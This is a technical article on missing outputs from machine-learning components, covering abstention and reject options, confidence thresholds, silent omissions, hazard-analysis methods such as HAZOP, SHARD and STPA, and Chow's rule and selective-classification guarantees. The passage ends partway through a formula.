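# Abstention, rejection and missing outputs from machine-learning components

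## What counts as a missing output

A machine-learning component is part of a larger system and learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It may find pedestrians in a camera image, sort mammograms into normal and suspicious, or turn a customer's message into a database query. Its output is missing when it gives no answer, or none that the rest of the system can use in time. A missing output can do harm, just as a wrong answer can.

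### From sensor to consumer

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) distinguishes the model from the component. The model is a function, $f: X \to Y$, from the set of possible inputs to the set of possible outputs, which a learning algorithm has fitted to examples. The component is the model plus the hardware and software around it, including pre-processing, which prepares the input, and post-processing, which filters or combines the model's raw results. So a model can produce a correct result that the component never passes on.

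Pai's example is a warning system for aircraft taxiing at an airport. The component searches images from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs, and when it confirms one, a controller sends an alert towards the cockpit. The controller is the *consumer*, meaning the software, machine or person that receives the component's output and acts on it. A self-driving car has a longer chain. The typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight vision components in the perception subsystem alone. Their outputs go to modules that merge the data and locate the vehicle, and then to planners that choose a path. In other systems, the input may come from a scanner or a person typing, and the consumer may be a radiologist or another program.

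Many models give each answer a *confidence score*, usually a number between 0 and 1, meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. The score may not match the true chance of being right. A *threshold* is a cut-off on that score. The component returns answers that score above the threshold and withholds or deletes those below it.

*Understand Object Detection*, an online lesson from Ultralytics, applies the company's YOLO26 object detector to a street photograph of a bus and four people. The detector returns a list in which each entry has a class, a box around the object and a confidence score. The bus scores 0.88, three of the people score between 0.85 and 0.87, and the fourth, who is half outside the frame, scores 0.65. All five stay on the list because their scores are above the default threshold of 0.25.

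### Deviation, failure and hazard

A *deviation* is a departure from what the designers wanted a component to do, whether or not any harm follows. Analysts search for deviations systematically in a HAZOP study, the method described in IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference from 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. It judges correctness against the system's function, not its written specification, because a service can comply with the specification and still be unacceptable to its users. This matters for abstention because a specification may allow a component to withhold an answer even though that leaves the consumer with nothing to act on.

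The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, defines a *hazard* as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Because a hazard belongs to the whole system, the handbook warns against listing component faults as hazards. For example, a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles is in a hazardous state, and brake failure is a possible cause.

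*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example of how a component can deviate from its job without immediately creating a hazard. An automated vehicle is approaching a stopped car, using a camera-based detector that feeds a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from earlier images. If the detector misses the car in one image, it has deviated from its job, but the tracker still has a record of the car and the vehicle can still respond to it. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker drops the car. Given the physics of this scenario, five more misses lead to a crash.

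Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) note in *The missing link* that location also matters, because a missed vehicle may be hazardous close by and harmless far away. In their hazardous example, a car is waiting to turn left at an intersection when consecutive misses leave an oncoming vehicle out of the data, and the car turns into its path.

Pai's aircraft system gives the arithmetic for a component that tolerates single misses. Its post-processing looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the model found it in at least six. Seven misses therefore prevent the confirmation. For a model that misses a visible sign in one image out of ten, the probability of that is

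$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, 0.1^{i}\, 0.9^{12-i} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about 5 in 100,000, against a target of less than 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The formula assumes that the misses are independent of one another. That is a generous assumption for video, since glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. Where misses come in runs, the true figure is higher.

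### Five ways an output goes missing

**The model abstains.** Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey models that return either a prediction or a symbol, ∅, that marks the input as rejected. They distinguish two grounds for rejection, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer in that region of the data, for instance because two classes overlap there. It is novel when it is too unlike anything in the training set. The consumer receives ∅ as a flag, which a screening programme can use to send the case to a human expert.

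**Post-processing deletes the detection.** A detector scores many candidate boxes for each object, and filters cut them down to a final list. One filter drops boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Another, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and dropping others of the same class that overlap it too much. Ultralytics warns that when two people stand shoulder to shoulder, this filter can delete one person's box as a duplicate. The consumer receives a list with an entry missing, or an empty list.

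**The model never detects the object.** The filter then has no candidate to delete. The National Academies trace such errors to ambiguous images (distant objects, low light, rain or fog), gaps in the training data and the tendency of learning methods to favour common cases over rare ones. The consumer receives the same list as it would after a deletion. Lowering the threshold can restore a deleted detection, but it does not help when the model never produced one. One remedy is a separate monitor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents one that uses the image and the detector's results to classify whether the detector has missed a safety-critical object, chiefly a person. It is designed to ignore unusual images in which the detector has missed nothing important.

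**The answer arrives too late.** Avižienis and colleagues class this as a timing failure. They also describe a halt, in which the output stays at a constant value, and silence, in which nothing arrives. When the consumer has to decide, it has either no value or an old one, such as the position of a cyclist half a second ago. An old value is harder to notice because, without a timestamp, it looks like a current one. The *STPA Handbook* explains why missing or delayed feedback is dangerous. A controller acts on an internal model of the process it controls, and without timely feedback to update it, that model can become inaccurate.

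**A language model refuses.** The model may decline a request, for example because its training led it to treat the request as harmful. A person using a chat window can read the refusal and rephrase the request. In a larger piece of software, the output may go to a program designed to take a number, a category or a block of code. If that program receives an apology instead, it may stop with an error or store the apology as if it were the answer.

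### Declared abstention and silent omission

For safety, the cause of a missing output often matters less than whether the consumer can tell that the output is missing. A *declared abstention* reaches the consumer with a flag indicating that there is no answer for this input. A *silent omission* is a missing output that the consumer cannot distinguish from a valid "nothing there" result. The distinction comes from an older one in dependable computing, where Avižienis and colleagues separate signaled failures from unsignaled ones. They add that the signaling mechanism can itself go wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by failing to signal a real loss.

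Object lists make silent omission easy. An ordinary list of detections has no entry for "there may be something here", and a planner that relies on the list alone treats any place without an object as empty. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.25. The detector has weak evidence of a person, but the planner receives the same list it would receive if the road were clear, and so treats the road as clear.

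Even a short omission can lead to a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined what happens when the vehicle ahead temporarily disappears from the perception data. On the highway, disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions came after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new detection and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, so the shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.7 seconds.

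An interface can distinguish unknown space from free space. The ROS Wiki's *costmap 2d* describes an obstacle map for robots in which each underlying cell can be free, occupied or unknown, with a special value for "no information". A setting can remove this distinction. Nav2's *costmap 2d*, the documentation of a robot navigation package, lists an option for tracking unknown space that is off by default. While it is off, the software treats unknown space as free, so users who keep the default may be making a safety decision without noticing.

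Checks for broken equipment also miss silent omissions. Pai corrects an earlier safety analysis of the aircraft system, which had equated a missing alert with the loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing while the braking system and the cockpit warning system are both operating normally. Software services have the same problem. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five failures in gateways, the programs that route requests to several language-model providers. Standard monitoring showed an error for three of them, but the other two were silent because every request returned the normal success code.

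In one of the silent cases, two processes handled the same conversation at the same time. Each read the history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back. The second write overwrote the first, so a turn was lost and the model's next reply was based on an incomplete history. Pandey and Singh noticed only because a separate benchmark of conversational consistency showed unexplained drops. Five cases are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but they do show that a success code is poor evidence of a complete result.

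A declaration also has to reach its consumer in a usable form, so whether an abstention is declared depends on the consumer as well as the component. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers 22 incidents in a production system built on language-model agents and counts at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed in the system but never reached a human in a form they could act on. A language model's refusal is declared to a person who reads it but silent to a program that accepts any text. The refusal becomes declared for the program too if the interface marks refusals in a separate field and the program checks that field.

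### What a threshold removes

The usual reason for withholding answers is to have fewer wrong ones, and the bus photograph shows this working. At a threshold of 0.10, the list has seven boxes, two of them false. One is a second box on a person already counted, and the other labels a different kind of road sign as a stop sign. Raising the threshold to 0.25 removes both. Raising it further to 0.75 removes only a correct box, the one on the half-visible person, which scored 0.65.

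One photograph is not enough to estimate rates, and Ultralytics warns against choosing a threshold from a single image. But in general, unless the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, a threshold high enough to remove all the wrong answers will also remove some right ones. The losses will be uneven, because objects only partly in view commonly get low scores. The detection of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van is therefore more likely to be removed than that of a pedestrian standing in the open.

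The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chow's rule (1970) gives the exact relationship for a component that can reject an input. The harm from withholding an answer depends on what the consumer does next. A radiologist may spend a few extra minutes on a flagged mammogram, but if a vehicle's component silently deletes a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die because nothing prompts the vehicle to slow down or look again. Ultralytics advises a lower threshold, with some false alarms, where a miss would do serious harm. False alarms in a car can also be dangerous, since a false detection of a pedestrian can trigger hard braking in front of the driver behind.

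## Applying the guideword "no" to a learned component

Engineers can look for missing outputs before a system is built. The established method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. A team examines the design part by part, using a short list of prompts called guidewords to imagine how each part could depart from its purpose. The guideword for a missing output is "no".

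### The steps of a HAZOP study

The team divides the system into *nodes*, such as pipes, pumps or software functions, and writes down what each one should do. It then pairs a guideword with a property of the node. For a pipe that should carry cooling water to a reactor, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". The team looks for causes (a closed valve), consequences (an overheating reactor) and safeguards (an alarm for low flow). If the safeguards are too weak, it recommends a change. It records each deviation in its own row of a worksheet.

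*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the method to robots that work close to people. One is a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. Before it starts, its battery must hold enough charge to raise the patient and sit them down again. In one row of the worksheet, the robot starts with too little charge and stops partway, and the patient may fall. In another row, the charge is sufficient but the robot's check wrongly fails, so it does not start. The worksheet lists the severity of this failure as "none", because its only effect is that the patient is confused.

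That rating applies while the patient is still seated. If the same faulty check stopped the robot halfway through the lift, the patient could fall. A row therefore has to record the situation as well as the deviation.

### Omission in software

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted HAZOP to software as SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). The nodes in SHARD are flows of information between components. Analysts start with the system's outputs and work backwards, so they have already recorded the effects of each faulty output when they reach an internal flow.

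Pumfrey treats each flow as a service that delivers a piece of information with a specific value at a particular time. It can fail in five ways, which are the SHARD guidewords:

- **Omission:** the information never arrives.
- **Commission:** information arrives when nobody needs it.
- **Early** and **late:** it arrives at the wrong time.
- **Value:** it arrives but is wrong.

An omission can be total or partial. In a repeating flow, such as a detector's results for successive camera images, it can also be single, repeated or periodic (every third result, for example). Analysts should consider these separately. The vehicle tracker described earlier drops a car after nine consecutive misses, so a long repeated omission would make it drop the car, but a periodic omission of every third result would not.

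Partial omissions from object lists are hard to classify. If a list arrives on time without one of the pedestrians, analysts could file the failure under "omission", because an entry is missing, or under "value", because the list as a whole is wrong. Pumfrey allows either, provided that analysts treat similar cases alike. A missing entry and a missing list still need different safeguards, because a check that a list has arrived detects only a missing list.

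A late output can also count as an omission. Many control systems work in fixed cycles. If an output arrives late but within its cycle, Pumfrey counts a timing failure. If it arrives in a later cycle, it counts as an omission in the cycle that needed it and a commission in the cycle where it arrives.

An omission by one function can cause a value error in the output of a later one. In Pumfrey's example, one function fails to produce raw data, so the next has nothing to filter and does not refresh a data store. A third function reads the store and, if it cannot detect that the data are old, calculates a result that is mathematically correct but no longer matches the real world. An analyst who looks only at the final output will see a wrong number, with no sign that anything was missing.

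Pumfrey's rules require analysts to record a deviation from fault-free behaviour even when a function detects a fault and flags it exactly as its specification requires. A detector that abstains as designed therefore gets its own row in the analysis, and the team has to work out what happens next.

### Guidewords for perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, returned to the original HAZOP guidewords because SHARD implicitly assumes simple flows, such as single numbers, whereas camera images are rich and complex. They reinterpreted the list for systems that use machine learning to understand a scene. Five of their ten guidewords concern missing outputs:

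| Guideword | Classical meaning | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Complete negation of the design intent | The system misses a relevant element of the scene |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | The system misses several elements |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease | The system misses an element that is there |
| Late | Late by the clock | The system identifies an object later than safe behaviour requires |
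| Intermittent | Not in the classical list | An element appears in some images but not others, or its class keeps changing |

The new meaning of "late" depends on when the vehicle needs to act, so analysts need a timing requirement to apply it. "Intermittent" could count as a special case of "no", but Molloy and McDermid added it so that analysts would consider flickering detections explicitly. Their example is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where the software repeatedly reclassified the victim.

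In the table, "no" and "part of" both describe one missed object. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that these two overlap with each other and with "more", "less" and "as well as", and suggest that experience might reduce the five to false positives and false negatives. They would consider keeping "more" and "less" for errors in counting objects of the same class. They use the same photograph of a pedestrian crossing to illustrate both "no" and "part of". In it, the detector has missed one person partly hidden behind another and two more partly hidden by trees. They consider this behaviour arguably still safe, because the detector found the pedestrian most at risk.

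Their worksheet has nine columns: function, parameter, guideword, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. In the rows for a lane-centring system, applying "not" to lane markings means the vehicle cannot orientate itself in its lane. On a motorway it may drift across lanes and confuse other drivers, and on a smaller road it may cross into oncoming traffic.

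Withheld answers have only a minor place in this analysis. For missing data on the curve of the lane, one listed cause is camera data that the system ignored or discarded. A separate list of perception failures includes objects that the system detects but cannot classify, and whose presence it then rejects. The guideword "no" applies to this case as it does to a broken camera, but the remedies differ. For a missing collision warning, Molloy and McDermid propose that sensors diagnose their own failures or that the system cross-check one sensor against another. Self-diagnosis would find a broken camera, but if the software rejects detections from a working camera, only the cross-check might reveal the loss.

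### Missing data under water

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extended the search for hazards into the model and its development. Its method, HILLS, has three levels. The system level covers hardware, software and data transmission. The lifecycle level covers building the model, including collecting and labelling data. The inner level covers the neural network, and the analysis treats each layer as a node if the network is small, or each block of layers if it is large. Deviations at the lifecycle and inner levels produce only "latent hazards", because they cannot cause an accident without passing through the rest of the system.

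The test case is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers itself in. A camera feeds an object detector, which sends its results to a path planner. Applying the guideword "no" to the attribute "action" on the flow from the camera to the detector gives the deviation "no action". A temporary loss of sensor data causes this deviation. The hazard is an "erratic trajectory", because the current disturbs a vehicle that does nothing, so "no action" is a poor fallback here. The proposed safeguards include an acoustic guidance system, a route planned in advance and a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain.

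HILLS uses shared guidewords to connect the levels. The lifecycle level contains the deviation "no localisation", in which the vehicle loses its estimate of its position. Because "no" occurs at both levels, analysts should check whether "no localisation" could cause "no action". Qi and colleagues concede that this works only in the ideal case where experts choose identical words. If one of them writes "position lost" instead, there is no shared guideword to link the two deviations.

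One of the HILLS safeguards, a camera monitor that checks for blank images, would not flag a detector that returns an empty list for a clear image of the dock. The method's new guidewords ("wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable") also do not distinguish a result that the model never produced from one that a filter withheld.

### Measuring the error of an absent output

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies outputs by their distance from a reference value, usually the true answer. An output within set bounds is accurate, and one outside them has an error. A separate safety threshold determines whether the output is hazardous, so an accurate output can still be hazardous if the threshold is stricter than the bounds. The paper also classifies outputs by whether designers would have expected the behaviour from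 testing. Together, the two classifications give four hazard contribution modes: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error.

They classify a missed pedestrian in dark clothing as "unexpected with error". This works for a silent omission, because an analyst can compare an empty list with a scene that contains a person. An abstention is harder to classify, because the symbol ∅ is neither a position nor a class and so has no distance from the true answer.

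An answer that a filter withholds is even harder to classify when the model was correct, because the component still delivered nothing. Smith and colleagues mention masking an output, or disengaging the component, only as protection against hazardous outputs. If the masked output was "pedestrian ahead", masking it creates an omission that none of the four modes describes.

One way to fit such cases in is to measure the error of whatever the consumer uses instead. If $y^*$ is the true value and $s$ is the substitute, the error is

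$$\varepsilon = |s - y^*|.$$

Suppose an obstacle is 20 metres away. The model estimates 21 metres, an error of 1 metre, but a filter withholds the estimate. If the planner falls back on its last value of 25 metres, the error is 5 metres. If it assumes the road is clear to the end of the sensor's 80-metre range, the error is 60 metres. The component did the same thing in both cases, so an analyst cannot classify a withheld output without knowing what the consumer uses instead.

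### A worksheet for a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a car approaches a crossing without traffic lights at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Once the detector reports a pedestrian, the car travels 2 metres before the brakes act and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

$$2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 12 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the report is missing for half a second, the car travels another 5 metres before it reacts, and the total becomes 17 metres. When a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car still stops with 23 metres to spare. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 14 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 20 km/h.

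A worksheet for this detector could look like the one below. The function is pedestrian detection, and the parameter is the presence of each person on or stepping onto the crossing. The hazard in every row is that the car enters the crossing while someone is on it.

| Case | Guideword | Deviation | Cause | What the planner receives | Harmless when | Hazardous when | Safeguard to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
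| Abstained | No | No answer for 0.5 seconds | Low sun, unlike the training images | A "no answer" flag | The person steps out 40 m ahead | The person steps out 14 m ahead and the planner waits for the next list | Begin braking when the flag arrives |
| Deleted | Part of | A list without one pedestrian | A half-hidden person scores 0.20 against a threshold of 0.25 | A normal list, one entry short | The car is already stopping for someone else | The person is alone on the crossing | Pass on low-scoring candidates near crossings in a separate list |
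| Late | Late | The correct list arrives 0.5 seconds late | Overloaded processor | The previous list | The person steps out 40 m ahead | The person steps out 14 m ahead | Timestamp each list and treat an old one as missing |
| Never detected | No | No candidate for the person in any image | Dark clothing against a dark background | The same list as for an empty crossing | The car is already stopping for someone else | The person is alone on the crossing | Cross-check with radar or lidar |

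The guideword "no" covers both the abstained and never-detected cases, and only the column for what the planner receives separates them. Molloy and McDermid's worksheet has no such column. SHARD comes closer, with a column for detection and protection where analysts record whether the system could notice the deviation. Without that information, a team might write a single row for "no" and enter the flag as a sufficient safeguard, even though the model raises no flag for a pedestrian it never detected.

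The "harmless" column also needs care, because in two rows the undetected person is safe only because the car is stopping for somebody else. Molloy and McDermid apply the same reasoning to their photograph. But once the detected person reaches the kerb, the car may set off towards the one it has missed. This luck belongs under "situation" and should not count as a safeguard.

### The size of the tables

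Four rows cover one parameter in one kind of place. With Molloy and McDermid's ten guidewords, four parameters for each pedestrian (presence, position, speed and direction) and three types of road, the same detector would need 120 rows. They also want a column for operating modes, because a wrong speed reading affects a car that is pulling away differently from one that is holding its speed. Three modes would bring the total to 360 rows.

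They warn of a "combinatorial explosion" and advise analysts to choose a suitable level of detail and to note when a guideword only repeats an earlier result. Guiochet's experience is more encouraging. For a factory robot that carries boxes of parts, the analyst considered 2,196 deviations in the messages between the robot and people. Only 87 had a meaningful interpretation, and 36 led to a recommendation. Each of Guiochet's three robot projects took less than half a month of one person's work. But these robots had between nine and fifteen defined uses, and a car on public roads encounters far more situations.

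Merging similar rows saves effort but is risky for missing outputs. A team in a hurry would probably merge the rows for a pedestrian the component abstained on, one whose detection was deleted and one it never detected, because all three look like "pedestrian not reported".

### Starting from the action that did not happen

The main alternative to HAZOP is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts treat safety as a control problem. They first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system's controllers and the commands each one gives, and identify which commands would be unsafe if they were missing, wrong, mistimed or stopped too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command.

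At the crossing, the controller is the planner, and the unsafe case is "the planner does not provide a braking command while a pedestrian is on the crossing". All four rows of the worksheet could then explain the same missing command. STPA can also reveal an explanation that a worksheet on the detector would not contain, in which the detector reports the pedestrian but the planner predicts that the person will wait at the kerb.

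*Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guide by Hawkins from the University of York, compares HAZOP and STPA on an automated lane-centring system. Applying seven HAZOP guidewords to 24 component functions gave 168 combinations and 113 hazardous malfunctions. STPA on the same system gave more than 1,000 causal factors. The counts measure different things and can't be compared directly, but they show that STPA also produces long tables. In STPA, a missing detection is identified during the search for causal scenarios, which Hawkins describes as the hardest step, with no systematic method and a heavy reliance on expertise.

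This is a good reason to use STPA and HAZOP together. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle but prefer a flow-based method for sensing. A team could use STPA to find the commands that must not be missing, then use HAZOP rows to list the ways the detector could cause them to be missing.

STPA can also cover correct answers that are withheld. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies STPA to software that contains machine-learning models and counts the checks on a model's output as controllers. One of its examples of an unsafe control action is output validation that suppresses correct answers. This approach analyses the filter itself, whereas Smith and colleagues treat it only as a protection.

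Hong and colleagues also used a language model to reduce the labour. They identified 145 possible losses for an assistant that recommends hiking trails, and the model helped them derive 1,159 hazards from these in a few minutes for less than two dollars. With human supervision, they merged the hazards into 50. The demonstration covers one application and does not show how many hazards the process missed. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three kinds of system, including one built on a generative model, and found that STPA's main steps applied with a few adaptations.

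Guidewords are harder to transfer to general-purpose models. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among the risk-management strategies for systems built on language models, but McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, regard the necessary classes of deviation as an open research problem. A deviation is a departure from an intended function, and engineers can state that function for a conventional system because its scope is narrow. For example, a pedestrian detector should report pedestrians. A general-purpose model has no single task, so whether a missing output counts as an omission depends on the application that uses it.

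McDermid and colleagues also consider analysis by hand "intractable" at the scale and pace of these applications. They propose tools that inject simulated deviations into models so that engineers can observe the effects. Missing outputs should be among the easier deviations to simulate, because a test program doesn't need the correct answer to drop, delay or blank a result.

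## How a confidence threshold decides when to answer

Designers use a confidence threshold to withhold some answers deliberately, and they can choose how many, whereas most missing outputs are accidents. In 1957, while studying character recognition, C. K. Chow worked out where to set such a threshold.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares two costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a withheld answer cost $c$ and a right answer cost nothing. For a given input, let $p$ be the probability of the most likely class. If the component answers with that class, it will be wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is also $1-p$. If it withholds the answer, the cost is $c$ whatever the truth is. It should therefore answer only when

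$$1-p \le c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p \ge 1-c.$$

The threshold depends only on $c$, the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a rejection costs €50 and an error costs €500, then $c = 0.1$. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the version for two classes. In that version the threshold is never below 0.5, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5. If a rejection costs more than half as much as an error, a two-class component should never abstain.

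At $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.9. Take 200 inputs whose most likely class has a probability of 0.85. If the component answers all of them, it makes 30 errors on average, for an expected loss of 30. If it withholds all 200 answers, the loss is $200 \times 0.1 = 20$. Chow's rule therefore rejects all 200 inputs, which withholds 170 correct answers on average.

That is between five and six right answers lost for each error avoided. Just below the threshold, the ratio is $(1-c)/c$, or nine to one at $c = 0.1$. The rule is best only if $c$ is accurate. If the true value is 0.15, answering and withholding both give a loss of 30, and if it is 0.2, withholding gives a loss of 40. The rule also uses one value of $c$ for every input, although a missing answer does far more harm in some situations than in others.

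Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, added a relation between errors and rejections. Suppose a designer raises the threshold slightly from $t$. Each newly rejected input had a probability of $1-t$ of getting a wrong answer, so the share of inputs with wrong answers, $e$, falls as the share of rejected inputs, $r$, rises:

$$\Delta e \approx -(1-t)\,\Delta r.$$

At a threshold of 0.9, ten more rejections remove one error. Engineers could therefore calculate the error rate from the rejection rates, without labelled examples.

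Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a trained model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this approach on remote-sensing images.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of inputs the component answers. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate among the answers if every error counts the same.

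Suppose a component receives 1,000 inputs. It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to its answers on 500 inputs, 0.95 on 200, 0.85 on 200 and 0.55 on 100, and each score equals the true chance that the answer is right. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls.

| Lowest score answered | Answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Right answers withheld | Total cost at $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
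| 0.99 | 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 415 | 55 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 225 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 900 | 90% | 45 | 5.0% | 55 | 55 |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 100% | 90 | 9.0% | 0 | 90 |

The cost is lowest in the 0.95 row, as Chow's rule predicts for a threshold of 0.9. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*:

```
Selective risk
9% |                              *
8% |
7% |
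6% |
5% |                         *
4% |
3% |
2% |               *
1% |     *
0% +-----+---------+---------+----+
        50%       70%       90%  100%
                Coverage
```

The curve steepens to the right because the last inputs to get an answer are the hardest. Researchers often compare confidence scores by the area under this curve (smaller is better). The curve does not show how many correct answers were withheld.

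### Choosing a threshold without naming a cost

Designers often cannot assign a value to $c$. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of setting the cost of disengaging an autopilot. The two costs may also be measured in different units, such as missed tumours and minutes of a radiologist's time.

A designer can also use the *bounded-improvement* model, which caps selective risk and maximises coverage, or the *bounded-coverage* model, which sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls controlling the share of abstentions in advance a critical requirement in practice. For example, if a clinic's radiologists can review only 300 of every 1,000 mammograms, the component has to answer the other 700.

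*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) credits Chow with solving a version of this problem in 1957. It points out that the designer must now estimate the threshold from data. Unlabelled inputs are enough for this, because the designer only has to count how many inputs score above each candidate threshold.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three models lead to the same kind of rule. For each input, the classifier compares the expected loss from answering, which here is the chance of being wrong, with a threshold. It answers if the loss is below the threshold, withholds its answer if the loss is above, and answers with some fixed probability if the two are equal.

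In the table, if selective risk is capped at 3%, the component answers the 700 inputs scoring 0.95 or more and a random 50 of the 200 that score 0.85. That gives 22.5 expected errors in 750 answers, or 3%. If coverage must instead be at least 80%, the component answers the same 700 inputs and a random 100 of the 200, and selective risk is 3.75%. Random selection is awkward in a safety case because the component may answer one of two identical inputs and reject the other, but this matters only when many inputs share a score.

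In both cases the threshold falls at a 15% chance of error, the same threshold Chow's rule gives when the cost $c$ is 0.15. So a team that caps the risk also chooses a value for $c$, perhaps without noticing.

The implied cost also changes with the mix of inputs. Suppose the component receives another 1,500 easy inputs that score 0.99. The extra right answers lower the error rate, so the 3% cap now allows it to answer all the inputs at 0.85 and about 28 of the 100 at 0.55, even though these inputs are no easier than before. This kind of cap could let a pedestrian detector guess more at busy crossings because the car spends more time on empty roads.

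Early work on neural networks mostly added a threshold to a classifier that was already trained. *SelectiveNet* (2019) trained the classifier and the rejection rule together for a required coverage. On photographs of house numbers, it had an error rate of 0.60% at 85% coverage, compared with 0.70% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its scores.

### Guarantees from held-out data

The table assumed that each score was the true chance of being right. A real network's scores may not be, so Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a way to choose a threshold that requires no such assumption. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk $r^*$, an acceptable chance of failure $\delta$, and $m$ labelled examples that the classifier has not seen in training. The steps are:

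1. Sort the examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the $n$ examples above the threshold and the $k$ errors among them.
3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would be very unlikely, by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold so that the component answers more inputs. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the search has tried $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ thresholds.

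Each trial could mislead by chance. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of trials keeps the combined chance below $\delta$.

A 2017 test of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. For a target error rate of 1% and $\delta = 0.001$, the component answered 78.6% of the test images with an error rate of 0.92%. In 10,000 such images, it would withhold about 2,140 answers, of which about 570 would have been wrong and about 1,570, nearly three quarters, would have been right.

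However, the published bounds look too tight. At the 1% target, the method accepted about 3,900 held-out images, with about 31 errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain 31 errors or fewer roughly one time in nine, so the data cannot rule out 1% with 99.9% confidence. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The results on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, have the same mismatch. The method is unaffected, but the tables overstate how much coverage a 99.9% guarantee allows.

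Guarantees against rare errors also need a lot of data. If a component makes no errors on $n$ accepted examples at a single preset threshold, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. A risk bound of 1 in 1,000 at $\delta = 0.001$ then requires about 6,900 error-free accepted examples.

**Conformal methods** extend these guarantees to other kinds of output and loss. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which chooses a setting that keeps the expected loss below a limit. The loss must have a maximum value and move in only one direction as the setting changes. The method also requires the held-out examples and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.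 The limit applies to the average over possible held-out samples, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of those samples.

Selective risk does not always move in one direction, because the answers that a higher threshold removes can be more accurate, on average, than those that remain. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two ways around this for language models. A method called COIN uses upper confidence bounds, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. Another, LEC, rewrites the requirement. Let $A$ be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it does not, and let $W$ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

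$$\mathbb{E}[A(W-\alpha)] \le 0,$$

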